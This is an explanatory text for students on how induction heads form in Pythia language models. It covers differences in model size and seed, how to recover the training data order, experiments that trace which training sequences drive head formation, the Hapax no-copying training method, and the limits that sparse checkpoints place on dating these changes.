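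Pythia models learn indirect object identification less smoothly than the first study suggested. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports that five of them, from 70M to 1.4B, go through a period in which they prefer the wrong name. In the example above, they favour "John", the name that occurs twice. The paper attributes this to models learning to copy a repeated name before they learn to suppress it. In the finished 160M model, one head attends strongly to the second "John" and lowers the logit for that name. The head's attention to the second "John" was 0.009 at step 2,000, when performance was lowest, and 0.849 at step 3,000.

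The researchers also looked for the source of the wrong preference. They took the output of the first layer's MLP on a control prompt and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. The last column of the table divides the resulting change by the depth of the dip:

| Model | Logit difference at the low point | Change after the replacement | Share of the dip removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | −2.33 | +1.81 | 78% |
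| 160M | −0.76 | +0.77 | 102% |
| 410M | −0.62 | +0.15 | 24% |
| 1B | −0.65 | +0.49 | 76% |
| 1.4B | −0.52 | +0.37 | 72% |

All five models have the dip, but the first MLP accounts for much less of it at 410M. There is no obvious reason for that size to differ from both its neighbours. Each row describes only one released model, so the difference may come from that training run rather than the model's size.

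Tigges and colleagues expected that harder tasks might depend more on model size. In an example from the original Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues found that the accuracy of models with at least 2.8B parameters began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data only after step 65,000. Smaller models mostly showed no such change. For multiplication with four worked examples in the prompt, the final accuracy gap linked to term frequency was 8.6 percentage points for the 160M model and 75.6 for the 12B model.

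### What else changes with size

Pythia holds the data, their order and the batch size constant, but the models differ in more than their number of parameters. EleutherAI lists these settings for all ten sizes:

| Model | Peak learning rate | Layers × heads per layer | Vector length | Head width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.00100 | 6 × 4 | 128 | 32 |
| 31M | 0.00100 | 6 × 8 | 256 | 32 |
| 70M | 0.00100 | 6 × 8 | 512 | 64 |
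| 160M | 0.00060 | 12 × 12 | 768 | 64 |
| 410M | 0.00030 | 24 × 16 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 1B | 0.00030 | 16 × 8 | 2,048 | 256 |
| 1.4B | 0.00020 | 24 × 16 | 2,048 | 128 |
| 2.8B | 0.00016 | 32 × 32 | 2,560 | 80 |
| 6.9B | 0.00012 | 32 × 32 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 12B | 0.00012 | 36 × 40 | 5,120 | 128 |

Head width is the length of a head's query, key and value vectors, and it equals the model's vector length divided by the number of heads per layer. It may matter for induction because Pythia's rotary embeddings rotate only a quarter of each query and key. A head in the 14M model has 8 rotated numbers for telling positions apart, and a head in the 1B model has 64.

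The learning rate is the most serious complication. The 70M model's rate is 8.3 times the 12B model's, and the ratio stays the same throughout training because all the models follow the same schedule. If more parameters made induction heads form sooner and a lower learning rate made them form later, the two effects could cancel, and the curves would line up even though size mattered.

According to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, the two largest models also started from a different kind of random initialisation because their configuration files left out a setting. These two models learned indirect object identification more slowly than the mid-sized ones. They also have the lowest learning rate, so their slowness could come from their size, learning rate or initial weights.

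Some pairs of models make cleaner comparisons than others. The 31M and 70M models have the same learning rate and the same number of layers and heads, but they differ in head width, and the 70M model has four times as many parameters outside the embeddings. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same layout of heads and fairly similar learning rates. The 1B model is the hardest to place in a series because it is shallower than its neighbours, has unusually wide heads and was trained in the bf16 number format.

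A student could separate the effects of size and learning rate more directly by training the 70M and 160M designs from scratch at learning rates of both 0.0010 and 0.0006, stopping each run at step 2,000. Each 160M run would take about nine hours, by the earlier estimate for a data-centre graphics processor.

### Why the result depends on the recipe

"Larger models form induction heads at the same token count" is a statement about models trained the way Pythia was. The equation from Aoyama and colleagues shows how easily another recipe could give a different answer. With B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence, it predicts that the induction score starts to rise at step

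U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048, which gives about step 390, or 820 million tokens. This fits Li's measurements, in which the scores were still flat at step 256.

Pythia's batches are unusually large for small models. Biderman and colleagues put them at four to eight times the standard size for models below 1 billion parameters. With the context size unchanged, the equation gives:

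| Sequences per batch | Predicted step | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 390 | 820 million |
| 256 | 650 | 340 million |
| 128 | 840 | 220 million |

Suppose a developer trained a small model with 128 sequences per batch and a large one with 1,024, as was common before Pythia. The small model would form induction heads after about a quarter as many tokens but twice as many steps. It would therefore appear to learn induction faster in a plot against tokens and slower in a plot against steps, and both differences would come from the batch size. The first release of Pythia had a milder version of this problem because three of its model sizes used twice the batch size of the others.

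Tigges and colleagues suggest that Pythia models of different sizes may learn skills at similar times because they were all trained on the same data. On this view, models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them. Comparing sizes cannot test this because the data never vary, so a test would require retraining models on altered data.

### A problem with the 2.8B files

A student should check the 2.8B model before including it in a size comparison. The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* reports faults in the standard pythia-2.8b repository. In some of its file formats, every checkpoint held the same, almost fully trained weights. In another, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint from the same step. EleutherAI was fixing the files when the post appeared.

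The induction test reveals the first fault because a real step 0 checkpoint has random weights and an induction score near chance. A high score at step 0 therefore means the file is wrong. The test could miss the second fault, which would produce a plausible curve.

The deduplicated 2.8B model may also be mislabelled. The blogger resumed training from the model's first checkpoint on both versions of the Pile, and the standard version consistently gave weights closer to the published ones. In the same test on the deduplicated 70M model, the deduplicated data gave the closer match, consistent with that model's label. The blogger calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. If the label is wrong, the "deduplicated" 2.8B model belongs in a comparison of models trained on the standard Pile.

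### Comparing models with different numbers of heads

The 14M model has 24 attention heads and the 12B model has 1,440, so a count of induction heads favours larger models. Three other summaries are useful, but each has a weakness.

The highest induction score in a model shows whether any head has learned the pattern, but noise tends to raise this maximum more in models with more heads. Suppose that scores before formation vary around 0.014 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The probability that at least one head passes 0.05 by chance is then about 20 per cent with 1,440 heads and less than 1 per cent with 48. A low threshold could therefore make formation appear too early in the largest models. At a threshold of 0.5, this effect is negligible.

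Dividing the number of heads above a threshold by the total number of heads corrects for larger models having more heads, but it can make those models look weaker than they are. Three induction heads make up 6 per cent of the heads in the 70M model and 0.2 per cent in the 12B model, and three may be enough in either. Reporting the number alongside the share lets readers see this.

**The total effect of ablation.** The student removes all heads above the threshold at once and measures how much of the model's skill disappears. With the crude baseline of 3.9 for 50 tokens per copy, the share of the skill lost is:

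(loss after ablation − original loss) / (3.9 − original loss)

If the loss rises from 0.5 to 3.2, the ablation has removed 79 per cent of the skill. This percentage is the fairest way to compare sizes because it doesn't depend on how many heads contribute to the skill. It is only meaningful once the original loss is well below 3.9. Heads below the threshold can also maintain the skill after the ablation, so the student should try at least two thresholds.

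### Ten seeds at five sizes

All the size comparisons so far rest mainly on one run per size, because training takes so much compute. Biderman and colleagues needed 1,030 GPU hours to train the 160M model and 72,300 to train the 12B model, and they trained the whole suite four times, counting both versions of the data and the retraining.

*PolyPythias* fills part of this gap. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine more models at each of five sizes: 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M. With the originals, that makes ten seeds per size, each with 154 checkpoints. In the 45 new runs, the seed changes the initial weights, the data order and which documents share a training sequence.

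The researchers measured gender bias, accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and how well probes could read linguistic information such as parts of speech from the models' vectors. Most of these measures began to improve around step 1,000 at every size. The probe results followed very similar paths across sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes for the accuracy-like measure.

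Models trained with different seeds can agree closely before they have learned much. On some benchmarks, their answers agreed most at about step 1,000, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). By step 10,000, kappa had fallen to about 0.5. The researchers suspect that the early models were all choosing the same wrong answers.

To look for phases in training, the researchers calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. They then used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for dividing a sequence into states, to sort the checkpoints into five states. The table gives the average step of each transition and its spread across seeds:

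| Size | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

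Timing was stable from 14M to 160M. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the zero for the first transition at 160M means only that all ten runs changed state at the same checkpoint. The 410M runs varied far more, even though the table leaves out the two most unusual ones. Differences between rows are harder to interpret because the researchers fitted the states separately for each size, so the first state at 70M need not correspond to the first at 160M.

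The two unusual runs are seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Both had spikes in training loss and sharp drops in accuracy, and both returned to earlier states instead of progressing in order. They left the normal sequence of states well before their accuracy fell, but this has limited use as a warning because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably. A student who uses the 410M seeds should plot all ten, label these two, and decide before measuring whether to include them in the average.

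*PolyPythias* did not measure induction scores, so it cannot show how much the formation of induction heads varies between seeds. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training configurations with three seeds each and found little variation in when the heads emerged. A student could use the new runs to test whether the same is true of Pythia.

Dahiya and Blondin found that the retrained 160M model's preference for the wrong name was strongest at step 2,850. In the released model, the suppressing head was already active at step 3,000, so the preference probably peaked earlier, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how much earlier.

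At 14M and 31M, the original models were trained on the deduplicated Pile and the nine new ones on the standard Pile, as *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* points out, so the original run at each size is not a fair comparison with the other nine. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection on Hugging Face still lists the deduplicated models as the originals. Using only seeds 1 to 9 avoids the problem.

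### Varying initial weights and data order separately

Only the 160M size has runs that vary the initial weights and the data order separately. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* describes six of them. Three change only the original model's data order and have "data-seed" in their names. The other three change only its initial weights and have "weight-seed" in their names.

To see which factor matters more, a student can measure the induction score at step 1,000 in the original model and all six variants, then compare the spread among models that differ only in initial weights with the spread among those that differ only in data order. Each group has only four models, including the original. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, so only a very large difference between the groups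 would be convincing. Every variant also shares either its initial weights or its data order with the same original run, and the result might be different with another original run.

### A size effect that disappears across seeds

Suppose a student measures the highest induction score at step 1,000 in the original 70M and 160M models and gets 0.40 and 0.62. It looks as if the larger model forms induction heads sooner. The student then repeats the measurement on the other nine seeds of each size. The 160M models have these names, and the student loads each one with `revision="step1000"`:

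```python
names = ["EleutherAI/pythia-160m"] + [
    f"EleutherAI/pythia-160m-seed{i}" for i in range(1, 10)]
```

The invented results are:

| Run | 70M | 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Seed 1 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Seed 2 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Seed 3 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Seed 4 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Seed 5 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Seed 6 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Seed 7 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Seed 8 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
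| Seed 9 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| **Mean** | **0.395** | **0.425** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.07** | **0.10** |

The original 160M run happens to have the highest score of the ten runs at that size. The difference between the means is only 0.03, compared with 0.22 between the two original runs. Its standard error is the square root of (0.07² + 0.10²)/10, or about 0.04, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.11. The data are compatible with no size effect or a small one in either direction, but they rule out one as large as the first comparison suggested.

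The question is about 70M and 160M models in general, so the sample size is the number of training runs. Testing the original two models on more random sequences, even 10,000, would have given the student very precise scores for those two models and made the gap of 0.22 look highly significant, but it would not have revealed the mistake.

The example compares scores at a fixed checkpoint because formation dates would be too coarse. If all 20 models first passed a threshold of 0.2 at step 1,000, the spread in their dates would be zero, however much the models differed.

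Ten seeds per size would usually be enough to detect a true difference of about 0.11 here. Pairing runs by seed number may make the comparison more sensitive. EleutherAI provides one set of data-order files per seed number, so seed 3 at 70M and seed 3 at 160M should have received the same text in the same order. If data order causes much of the variation, subtracting the scores within each pair removes some of it. In the invented data, pairing doesn't help, because seeds that score high at 70M don't tend to score high at 160M.

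## The fixed data order and experiments on causes

EleutherAI published the order in which the Pythia models received their training text, so a student can look up the exact text a model processed between two checkpoints. The published order also makes it possible to test the effect of chosen sequences by starting two training runs from the same weights and giving them batches that differ only in those sequences. Apart from small numerical noise, any difference between the runs then comes from those sequences. Biderman and colleagues ran such an experiment, changing how often gendered pronouns appeared in the training text.

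### Recovering the batches between steps 1,000 and 2,000

The batch numbers start at zero, so a model at step 1,000 has processed batches 0 to 999. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 it processes batches 1,000 to 1,999, which contain 1,024,000 sequences, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The project's README, in the newer copy at ecosyste.ms, describes how to extract them:

1. Clone the Pythia repository and install PyTorch, NumPy, tqdm and huggingface_hub.
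2. Download the dataset `EleutherAI/pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled`, or `EleutherAI/pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled` for the deduplicated models. The README's example calls `hf_hub_download` without the file name that this function needs. The function `snapshot_download` fetches the whole dataset.
3. Merge the 21 data files with `utils/unshard_memmap.py` and copy `document.idx` into the same folder.
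4. Run the viewer script on the chosen range:

```sh
python3 utils/batch_viewer.py --conf_dir utils/dummy_config.yml \
  --load_path pile_merged/document --save_path batches_1000_1999/ \
  --start_iteration 1000 --end_iteration 2000
```

5. Load the resulting file, `indicies.npy`, with NumPy and count its rows. There should be 1,024,000. If there are 1,024 more, the script has included batch 2,000, and the student can drop it.

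Each row has 2,049 tokens, one more than the model's input length, because the model predicts the last token but doesn't take it as input. EleutherAI joined documents end to end with a special token between them, so a row often starts in the middle of one document and contains parts of several others.

Disk space is the main obstacle to using the fixed data order. The data files listed for EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* are 30 GB each. All 147 million sequences take up about 600 GB at two bytes per token, and merging the files requires about another 600 GB.

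There is probably a shortcut. The total size suggests that the sequences lie end to end in training order, in which case these 1,000 batches take up 4.2 GB of the first file, and a student can read them without the other 20:

```python
import numpy as np

rows = np.memmap("document-00000-of-00020.bin", dtype=np.uint16,
                 mode="r", offset=1000 * 1024 * 2049 * 2,
                 shape=(1000 * 1024, 2049))
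```

The index file records where each sequence starts, so it is worth checking the layout against it first.

For the deduplicated models, a more convenient source is the copy of their training data published by the Hugging Face user pietrolesci. It has one file per 1,000 steps, and students can query it without downloading all of it. The file `train-001000.parquet` holds batches 0 to 999, so the next file holds the batches needed here. This data only matches models trained on the deduplicated Pile. With a standard model, the code would still run, but it would return text that the model had not received at those steps.

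### Whether the data are still available

Both tokenised datasets appeared to be available in March 2026, when the card for EleutherAI's *pile preshuffled seeds* (32.1 GB of index files for the runs with other data orders) still directed users to them. A teacher should still try the download shortly before a course begins.

The raw text is harder to obtain. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the original Pile is no longer available for download. EleutherAI's copy on Hugging Face depends on a loading script that version 4 of the `datasets` library no longer supports, according to a warning in the source code of Oumi, a library for training models. The tokenised files are also the better choice because tokenising the raw text again might not reproduce the data order.

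The data's terms of use are unclear. The file listing for the standard tokenised data shows no licence, the page for EleutherAI's *pile* gives the licence only as "other", and pietrolesci refers users back to EleutherAI. A cautious course would have each student download the data from the source and would share step numbers and code instead of text.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

Continuing training exactly as before requires more than a checkpoint's weights. Pythia's optimizer, Adam, adjusts each weight using running averages of its recent gradients, and the ordinary model files omit these averages. According to the README, EleutherAI provides them publicly only for the final step. The newer card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* lists them for every saved step of the 1B model, so readers may want to look for similar repositories for other sizes.

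Without the optimizer's averages, a student can still run a fair experiment by restarting training twice from the same weights with an empty optimizer, once with the original data and once with the altered data. The run on the original data is the control, rather than the released model, because any difference from the released model could come from the restart itself.

The batch must also stay at 1,024 sequences to match Pythia. On a single GPU, the program can process 16 sequences at a time and add up the gradients from 64 of these groups before each update.

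Ignoring a sequence's contribution to the update is a better way to remove it than deleting it from the file. Deletion would move every later sequence forward one place, which would slightly change every later batch.

### Finding the text that builds an induction head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Chen, Luo and Pan, is the most detailed use of Pythia's data order to study induction heads. The researchers wanted to know which training sequences help a particular head form. Testing each sequence by retraining the model without it would take about a million runs, so they estimated the effects with influence functions.

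An influence function estimates how a measured property of the model would change if one training sequence counted slightly more. For a sequence z and a measure f of how well the head works, the formula is:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. L(z) is the model's loss on the sequence. Training moves the weights against ∇L(z), which is why the formula has a minus sign. If that movement would also increase f, the influence is positive. The Hessian, H, describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse reduces the effect of directions in which a change would sharply raise the loss on other training text.

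Suppose a head has only two weights, and a small increase in either raises f by the same amount. The loss has a curvature of 8 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Sequence A has a loss gradient of −4 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so its influence is 4/8, or 0.5. Sequence B has gradients of 0 and −2, so its influence is 2/1, or 2. B has a smaller gradient than A but four times the influence, because the loss on the rest of the data rises only slowly as the second weight changes.

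The researchers calculated all three parts of the formula using only the weights of one head. This greatly reduces the computation and keeps it focused on that head, but it misses indirect effects, such as a sequence that helps an induction head by first strengthening the previous-token head it depends on. H is too large to calculate exactly, even for one head, so they used a standard approximation called EK-FAC.

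For an induction head, f measures how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. For a previous-token head, f is the head's average attention to the preceding token. In that case, the calculation covers only the query and key weights.

The formula's derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of its loss, which is not true early in training. The influence scores are therefore only predictions about which sequences matter, and the researchers tested them by retraining.

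### Removing and repeating the influential sequences

They trained the 14M, 31M, 70M and 160M models from scratch with Pythia's original settings, seed and data order, saving checkpoints much more often than EleutherAI had. In each model they chose one strong induction head and scored every sequence from the period around its formation:

| Model | Head | Steps covered | Sequences scored | Sequences removed or repeated |
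|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.3 | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 31M | 4.3 | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70M | 4.3 | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160M | 5.10 | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 removed, 100,000 repeated |

The paper describes the altered share as at most 10 per cent, which is correct for every row except the repetition experiment on the 160M model, where it was 12 per cent. These are shares of the scored sequences, and 100,000 sequences are only about 0.07 per cent of everything a Pythia model processes in training.

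In one set of runs, the researchers removed the most influential sequences by ignoring their gradients. In another, they inserted extra copies of these sequences shortly before the head formed or while it was forming. In the control runs, they removed or inserted the same number of randomly chosen sequences. This control is especially important for insertion, because 100,000 extra sequences fill about 98 batches, and any extra training might help a head to form.

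Removing the influential sequences delayed or weakened the induction head, while removing random ones had a negligible effect. Repeating the influential sequences made the head form sooner than repeating random ones did. The same was true of previous-token heads. For the 14M model, ranking the runs by how much ablating the head lowered the correct token's logit gave the same order as ranking them by induction score.

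Runs with sequences removed and runs with sequences repeated eventually reached similar scores, so the influential text changed how fast the head formed more than whether it formed. This makes sense because the remaining 90 per cent of the data also contained plenty of repetition.

### Why repetitive text matters

The most influential sequences contain long-range repetition, often in text that a person would consider junk. Examples include LaTeX source, XML files with repeated tags and blocks of encoded data, PHP code, database rows, and one sequence that repeats "Aczg" over and over. Induction can predict many of the tokens in all of these.

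The researchers also built a stricter control from sequences that matched the influential ones in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, type of source and variety of tokens. Inserting the influential sequences still had a larger effect than inserting the controls, so repetition does not fully explain their effect.

The top tenth of sequences accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Sequences chosen for one induction head in the 14M model scored roughly ten times higher for other induction heads than for most unrelated heads.

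The researchers divided the data into blocks of 100 steps and found influential sequences spread evenly across them, without the burst of repetitive text one might expect just before the induction score jumps. They scored only the period around formation, less than 1 per cent of training, so the result does not cover the rest.

They then tested whether the timing of particular sequences mattered. Between steps 1,400 and 1,500 of the 14M model's training, they replaced the influential sequences with influential ones from earlier or later steps. These worked about as well as the originals, and clearly better than random replacements. Even when they ignored 95 per cent of the sequences in this period, the induction score continued to rise.

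A sudden change in a model therefore does not require a sudden change in its data. The researchers suggest that the pressure to learn induction builds steadily until the head forms, and that repetitive text makes it form sooner. Their results fit this account but do not explain why the final rise is so steep.

The researchers also used the finding to create artificial training text. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, extract about 900 patterns from the 2,000 most influential sequences for the 14M model and write programs to generate new text from those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the measured period by 10 to 16 per cent in all four models. In the 160M model, it raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text generated from patterns found with the 160M model raised it only to 0.521. A student could therefore use a very small model to find influential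 text and then test that text in a larger one.

### The link to in-context learning

The researchers also measured in-context learning in the altered runs. Their score was the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the first 50, a slight variation on Olsson and colleagues' score. In-context learning got worse when they slowed the formation of induction heads and improved when they sped it up.

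They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, although they accept that hidden factors may remain. One such factor is the text itself, because removing repetitive sequences affects every part of the model, and other components that use repetition would also develop more slowly. The experiment shows that the choice of text affects both measures, but it does not prove that the effect on in-context learning passes through the induction heads.

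### Training without a reward for copying

For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first released in 2025 as *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin and colleagues trained a 1B model on Pythia's recipe for 19,900 steps. They removed most of the reward for copying by leaving out the loss on a token whenever the token completed a pair that had already occurred in the same sequence. They call this method Hapax, after a term for words that occur only once in a text.

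If a passage mentions "Harry Potter" twice and each name is one token, the method excludes the second "Potter" but keeps the second "Harry", because an induction head cannot predict where a repeated phrase will begin. The model still receives the whole passage as input. Overall, the method excluded 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens, or 31.7 per cent.

A control run excluded the same number of tokens from each sequence but chose them at random. The table compares the models at step 5,000, when the control run ended:

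| Training | Accuracy at completing a repeated random sequence | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens excluded | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Repeated pairs excluded | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Losing almost a third of the training signal therefore made little difference by itself, and the effect depended on which tokens the model lost. In the Hapax model, only one head ever exceeded an induction score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and high scores emerged gradually over 1,800 steps. Six of the Hapax model's ten highest-scoring heads made the correct token less likely.

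Before adopting this method, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress the heads directly. When they penalised induction-style attention, the scores fell, but the model still learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. In a 160M model, they reset the weights of every head whose score passed 0.3, and the model developed about three times as many induction heads as usual. Blocking one way of copying was not enough while the training text still rewarded it, and changing that reward worked better.

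### Which abilities survived

The Hapax model did badly on tasks whose answer appears in the prompt. Accuracy at picking the first item from a list of three fell from about 95 per cent to 19 per cent. The model did worse on all but one of the tasks of this type that showed a statistically significant difference.

Tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, which Şahin and colleagues call abstractive, were different. In one example, the prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt, and the model has to answer "Cairo". The researchers tested 34 abstractive tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt.

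Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the worked examples by chance and a model can copy it. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which no worked example had the correct answer. The table gives the average accuracy, with the ordinary model first and the Hapax model second:

| Type of task | Tasks | Usual prompts | Correct answer kept out of the examples |
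|---|---|---|---|
| Changing letters and similar rules | 8 | 28.6%, 27.3% | 25.7%, 31.7% |
| Grammar and word relations | 4 | 30.3%, 39.8% | 30.3%, 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge | 11 | 18.1%, 18.8% | 12.4%, 21.4% |
| Translating single words | 8 | 4.3%, 6.1% | 4.3%, 6.1% |
| Judging whole sentences | 3 | 39.2%, 9.4% | 4.7%, 18.1% |
| All | 34 | 20.6%, 19.5% | 15.1%, 22.1% |

The two models performed almost equally overall with the usual prompts. The Hapax model could still infer a task from examples and apply it to a new case, except when judging whole sentences. When the examples did not include the correct answer, the two models acquired this ability at similar points in training.

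The last column probably overstates the Hapax model's ability. In a task with two answers, such as classifying a review as positive or negative, keeping the correct answer out of the examples means that all five show the wrong one, which pushes a model that tends to copy toward the wrong answer. Part of the Hapax model's lead may therefore come from the ordinary model's tendency to copy rather than from greater skill at the task.

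Hapax reduces induction without eliminating it, so the experiment cannot show that these abilities need no induction at all. A stricter version also excluded pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5 per cent of the training signal and lowered repetition accuracy by 89 per cent relative to the ordinary model. The stricter model did worse than the ordinary one on most abstractive tasks with the usual prompts, but it did better in 16 of the 26 significant comparisons when the correct answer was kept out of the examples. Its lower scores are hard to interpret because it also lost much useful training signal unrelated to copying.

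The main comparison used one seed, but two additional seeds and a 2.8B model showed similar trends. Function-vector heads, which carry information about what task the examples demonstrate, may explain the surviving abilities. They still developed in the Hapax model and remained important for abstractive tasks.

### Whether the two results conflict

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that in-context learning got worse when induction heads formed more slowly, while Şahin and colleagues found that much of it remained when induction was weak. The two studies measured different abilities.

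The first used a score based on the loss at different positions in ordinary text. Şahin and colleagues also found that a similar score got worse in the Hapax model. But when they counted only tokens that induction could not predict, the two models were statistically indistinguishable, and the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement. The usual score mainly reflects copying, because so many tokens in ordinary text complete a pair that occurred earlier.

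Both studies therefore support the view that induction heads and copying develop together. Only Şahin and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a task from examples and produce a new answer, and their results suggest that this ability depends much less on induction. The broader claim that induction heads are the basis of all in-context learning looks doubtful.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether changing the data has a lasting effect, but they changed it in different ways. One removed about a tenth of the sequences, which left most repeated text in place, and induction heads recovered. The Hapax experiment removed the reward for repeated pairs throughout training, and induction heads stayed weak.

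It would still be useful to retrain a larger model without the influential sequences and test it on abstractive tasks. The retraining experiments in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used models of at most 160 million parameters, which may be too small to do those tasks well.

### A controlled test for a class

If a student plots a model's induction score and its accuracy on subject-verb agreement at ten checkpoints, the two may be highly correlated even if neither affects the other, because both depend on the amount of training. Adding checkpoints would make the two curves more precise but wouldn't solve this problem.

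The fixed data order makes it possible to compare models at the same step instead. A suitable class experiment has three runs with the same initial weights and the same batches. The first uses the data unchanged, the second excludes repeated pairs from the loss, and the third excludes the same number of random tokens from each sequence. This function marks the repeated pairs:

```python
def repeated_pairs(row):
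    seen, mask = set(), [False]
    for pair in zip(row[:-1], row[1:]):
        mask.append(pair in seen)
        seen.add(pair)
    return mask
```

In the Transformers library, setting a token's label to −100 excludes it from the loss. At each checkpoint, the student records the induction score and the improvement in loss between tokens 50 and 500, once for all passages and once for passages in which neither token completes an earlier pair. Suppose the invented results are:

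| Run | Induction score | Improvement, all passages | Improvement, no repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Random tokens excluded | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Repeated pairs excluded | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In the unchanged run, all three measures might have risen together. The comparison shows that the reward for copying caused most of the induction score and the overall improvement, but had almost no effect on the improvement without repeated pairs. It does not show that the heads produced the overall improvement. To test that, the student also needs to ablate the heads, or change them without changing the data, as Olsson and colleagues did with smeared keys.

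The published experiments are too large to repeat in a course. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used about 800 hours on A100 graphics processors. One 1B run like those Şahin and colleagues trained would take about 26 days on a single processor sustaining 100 trillion operations a second.

A 70M model with smaller batches is more realistic. The first 240 Pythia batches contain 503 million tokens and take up about 1 GB. Split into batches of 128 sequences, they provide 1,920 training steps. The equation from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads would start to form at about step 840, early enough to watch them develop. Each run would take about half an hour at 100 trillion operations a second, or two to three hours on a processor a fifth as fast. The three runs would fit into a day, and repeating them with two more seeds would show whether the differences between them exceed the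 normal variation between runs.

Even smaller models may be enough for experiments on causes. Şahin and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Murfet (2026) in which changing the weight given to particular tokens could speed up, delay or prevent induction in a model with 3 million parameters.

Students without a graphics processor can still use the data order. They can take ten sequences from each of the 1,000 recovered batches, calculate the share of tokens that complete an earlier pair, and plot it in blocks of 100 steps. Once the data are on disk, this takes a few minutes at most on a laptop. If the share stays flat while the induction score climbs, a burst of repeated pairs did not cause the climb. Testing what did cause it requires retraining.

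## What the gaps between checkpoints hide

EleutherAI published the training text for all 143,000 of Pythia's steps, but the weights at only 154 points. The checkpoints around the time induction heads form are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, or 1.07, 2.10 and 4.19 billion tokens. The total number of training tokens doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000. No other gap between checkpoints adds more tokens, and no other gap after step 1 increases the total by a larger factor.

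### Dating a change to an interval

Suppose a head's induction score is 0.02 at step 512 and 0.60 at step 1,000, and the student counts a head as formed once it reaches 0.3. The head formed between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens into training. Step 1,000 is only the latest point at which it could have formed. A curve fitted through the points gives a more precise number, but the precision comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

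The speed of the change is just as uncertain. The rise could have taken ten steps or nearly all 488, so the slope on the plot is only a lower bound on how steep the rise was.

This function returns the interval for a dictionary that maps each step to a score:

```python
def formation_interval(scores, threshold):
    last_below = None
    for step in sorted(scores):
        if scores[step] >= threshold:
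            return last_below, step
        last_below = step
    return last_below, None
```

In the example it returns `(512, 1000)`. If the first checkpoint already passes the threshold, the earlier limit is `None`, because the data give only the later limit. A student can report the result as "between steps 512 and 1,000 (1.07–2.10 billion tokens), at a threshold of 0.3" and shade that range on the plot.

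We can tell from the data that one change came before another only if the first change's interval ends at or before the checkpoint where the second's begins. If a previous-token head and an induction head both cross their thresholds between steps 512 and 1,000, the measurements fit either order. There is good theoretical reason to expect the previous-token head first, but that order is then an assumption. The choice of threshold can also move a change into a different interval. Li's previous-token scores were 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000, so the change came before step 512 with a threshold of 0.3 and after it with a threshold of 0.5.

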